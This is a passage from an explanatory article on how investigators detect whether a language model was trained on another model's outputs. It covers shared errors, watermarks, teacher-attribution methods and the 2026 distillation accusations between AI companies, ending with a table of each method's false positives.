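But the two models may have made the same mistakes because they learned from the same books and websites. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, and a popular misconception appears in everyone's training data. Suppose that in each question one wrong option attracts 80% of the models that miss it, while the other two attract 10% each. Two unrelated models then match with probability

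0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66,

which comes to about 53 of the 80 questions. The observed 60 is only 1.7 standard deviations above that.

Nobody knows in advance how tempting each wrong option is, so investigators need a comparison model with similar accuracy and similar training data but no training on the suspected teacher's outputs. If the learner gives the teacher's wrong answer on 60 questions, that is weak evidence of transfer when the comparison model does so on about 53, and much stronger evidence when it does so on only 30. Several comparison models are better than one because they show how much the number of matches varies.

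In chess, an investigator might check whether a network trained to predict Stockfish's moves repeats the ones that Stockfish chose in 50 milliseconds but would reject after a longer search. Any player that cannot calculate far ahead might choose some of those moves, so the investigator would also need to test a network trained on a different engine's moves for comparison.

A teacher model's peculiarities pass to the model trained on its outputs. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) shows that these peculiarities can be specific enough that, for some examples, an investigator can tell from the student model whether the teacher was trained on them.

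### Watermarks that survive training

The owner of a teacher model can make transfer easier to detect by watermarking the model's text. In one common scheme, a program uses the previous few tokens and a secret key to select part of the vocabulary, called the green list, for each new token, and slightly raises the probability of the tokens on that list. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

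Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, tested whether a watermark passes to a model trained on watermarked text. The watermark favors tokens on "green lists", which in their tests held a quarter of the vocabulary. A model that has never trained on the watermarked text should therefore produce about 250,000 green tokens in a million, with a standard deviation of 433. A model that produced 252,000 would be 4.6 standard deviations above that, which happens by chance about once in 500,000 tries. A bias of a fifth of a percentage point is thus easy to detect over a million tokens, though not in a single answer.

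In one experiment, a Llama model with 7 billion weights wrote 100,000 instructions and answers, and another Llama model was fine-tuned on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked text. When 5% of the text was watermarked and the researchers could run the fine-tuned model themselves, the probability of a signal this strong arising by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

Sander and colleagues fed the learner watermarked text from the teacher and checked what it predicted at each point, because counting green tokens in the learner's ordinary output did not work well. Each context has its own green list, so the learner is biased only in contexts that appeared in its training data. They counted each combination of tokens only once and ignored those that the learner could have copied from its input. Without these precautions, the test can flag a model that was not trained on the teacher's output.

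The watermark method can also work when investigators see only the learner's answers, and when they don't know which of the teacher's outputs it trained on. For text without a watermark, the researchers' alternative method required both the learner's probabilities and a record of the suspected text.

When all the training text carries a watermark, the signal can be strong enough to detect in single passages. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark for language models that are made of many specialised parts. The researchers fine-tuned a model of a different design on 40,000 passages written by a watermarked teacher. Their detector flagged 79.2% of the learner's texts when one teacher was used and 81.1% with another. For control learners, whose teachers had no watermark, it flagged 1.4% and 1.3%. These error rates are slightly above the 1% that the detector was set to allow, so the researchers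 advise including control learners when choosing the threshold.

In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) choose the teacher's tokens to leave a detectable mark on a model later fine-tuned on them. They use a stand-in model to estimate which tokens would make the mark easiest to detect. They report stronger detection with little loss of quality, even when the fine-tuned model's design is unknown.

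A watermark has to be in place before anyone collects the text, and further training can weaken or remove it. A positive result also doesn't show how the text reached the learner. People publish the output of language models, so a developer could collect watermarked text from the web without using the teacher.

### Identifying a teacher without a watermark

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) distinguishes between asking whether a model's weights came from another model's, for example through fine-tuning or compression, and asking whose outputs the model was trained on. A model can learn from a system's outputs without inheriting any of its weights, as the ChessBench networks did from Stockfish.

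In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the teacher from the learner's writing. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on the outputs of one of five larger models. The obvious methods failed. Measures of similarity between the learner's texts and each candidate's did little better than guessing, and the true teacher did not reliably predict its own learner's text best.

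Grammar was more informative. The researchers reduced sentences to sequences of parts of speech, such as "determiner, adjective, noun, verb", and took the 50 most common sequences of length four. A simple classifier trained on the teachers' use of these sequences picked the learner's teacher with 51% to 71% accuracy on seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. Sequences of actual words gave 44% to 68%. The classifier always picks one of the candidates, even if the true teacher is not among them.

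Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, obtained much better results by comparing the learner with an earlier version of itself. Let ℓ(learner) and ℓ(earlier) be the average loss of each version on a candidate teacher's text. The candidate's score is

ℓ(earlier) − ℓ(learner),

which measures how much easier that candidate's text has become for the learner to predict. Suppose the loss on candidate A's text fell from 1.20 to 0.90, and the loss on candidate B's from 0.80 to 0.75. The learner predicts B's text better, but only because B writes more predictably. A scores 0.30 and B 0.05, so A is the likelier teacher.

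Rawat and colleagues tried this on learners they had trained themselves and on seven public models known to have learned from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They first tried to identify the teacher from a list of candidates that included it. They then tried the harder task of judging whether the teacher was on the list at all, and removed it from the list to measure false alarms.

| Test | Their own learners | Public models |
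|---|---|---|
| Names the true teacher | 19 of 19 | 7 of 7 |
| Detects that a listed candidate was the teacher | 13 of 19 | 6 of 7 |
| False alarms, when the threshold was set using the same teacher's other learners | 0 of 19 | 0 of 7 |
| False alarms, when it was set using other teachers only | 5 of 19 | not tested |

Six of the 13 detected learners had trained on one reasoning model and six on another. The method detected only one of the seven that had trained on a Llama model, which gives short answers without written reasoning. When the researchers used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method failed to identify the right teacher for any of the public models. This is a serious limitation, because many companies hide their models' reasoning. The false alarms show a second limitation, that a threshold that suits one teacher may be wrong for another, and an investigator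 of an unknown case cannot tell which threshold is right.

Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, also examined models of uncertain origin. Among the candidate teachers for DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and an early version of the Chinese model QwQ ranked near the top. The researchers call these results preliminary, partly because the candidates may have learned from one another. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, they had no suitable earlier version, so they used GPT-2. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ ranked highest, but the researchers consider any conclusion highly uncertain.

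They also found that o1 uses unusual characters, such as special dashes and symbols, more often than other models, and that its learners pick this up. They measured an effect of between 0.057 and 0.073 for four learners of o1. The effect was also significantly above zero, though at most 0.037, for three Google models that they did not expect to have learned from o1. Statistical significance is therefore not enough to show distillation, and the size of the effect has to be compared with that in unrelated models.

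Another method, from *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025), compares how probable each step of the learner's reasoning is under different models. Given a learner trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and two candidate teachers, the method could identify DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher "to some extent".

### Disputes between companies

Companies have based their public accusations mostly on records of who used their models, and much less on tests of the models suspected of learning from them. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. OpenAI had made similar allegations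 about DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee, as Liu (2026) reported in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*. DeepSeek had not publicly responded to OpenAI's allegations.

Such records can show that someone collected a model's outputs on a large scale. Anthropic reported no test of the accused companies' models, so its statement does not establish how much those models learned from Claude. Anthropic also warned that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. In effect, it predicted that skills would transfer but certain dispositions would not. Skills and dispositions have each transferred in some experiments and not in others, so this prediction would have to be tested on the accused companies' models.

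A second dispute concerned Moonshot's model Kimi K3. In July, a White House official accused the company of large-scale distillation. Hours later, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Moonshot denied that K3 was a product of distillation. Shen (2026) quoted researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence (*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

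On September 30, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of being at the core of an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Its evidence, described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, was again a record of requests, in this case 16,000 from over 4,000 users. OpenAI said that the attempts were not necessarily successful and that it was not sure a single actor was behind them all. Most of this activity came on July 24 and 25, when K3 was already public, so it cannot explain K3's abilities at release, though it could have contributed to later models.

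Heavy use of a model can also have purposes other than training. Anthropic alleges, according to Tom's Hardware, that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. A company that does this may be reselling the answers, saving them for training, or both. Only the company's records or a test of its later models could show which.

Many models are related, which makes test results harder to interpret. The American company Thinking Machines fine-tuned its model Inkling on outputs from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. If Kimi K2.5 had learned from Claude, Inkling might carry traces of Claude even if Thinking Machines had never collected Claude's outputs. A test could correctly detect those traces, but an accusation against Thinking Machines based on that result would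 be wrong.

### Methods and their false positives

| Method | What a positive result shows | Commonest false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Games, puzzles and other skill tests | The learner performs well on tasks of that kind | It had the skill already or learned it from other data |
| Agreement with the teacher | The outputs match on the inputs tested | Both systems are accurate |
| Comparison with learners of a neutral teacher | The teacher's disposition affected the learner's behaviour | A chance difference between a few random seeds |
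| Asking the learner about its goals | The learner describes itself in a certain way | It repeats descriptions from its training text |
| Shared errors | The two models have some influence in common | Both learned the same popular misconceptions |
| Watermark test | The learner trained on text from the marked teacher | The text came from the web or through another model |
| Parts of speech | Which listed candidate the learner's writing most resembles | The true teacher is not on the list |
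| Comparison with an earlier version | The learner has moved towards a candidate's way of writing | The candidate is a relative of the true teacher |
| Account records | Someone collected the teacher's outputs | The requests served customers or some other purpose |
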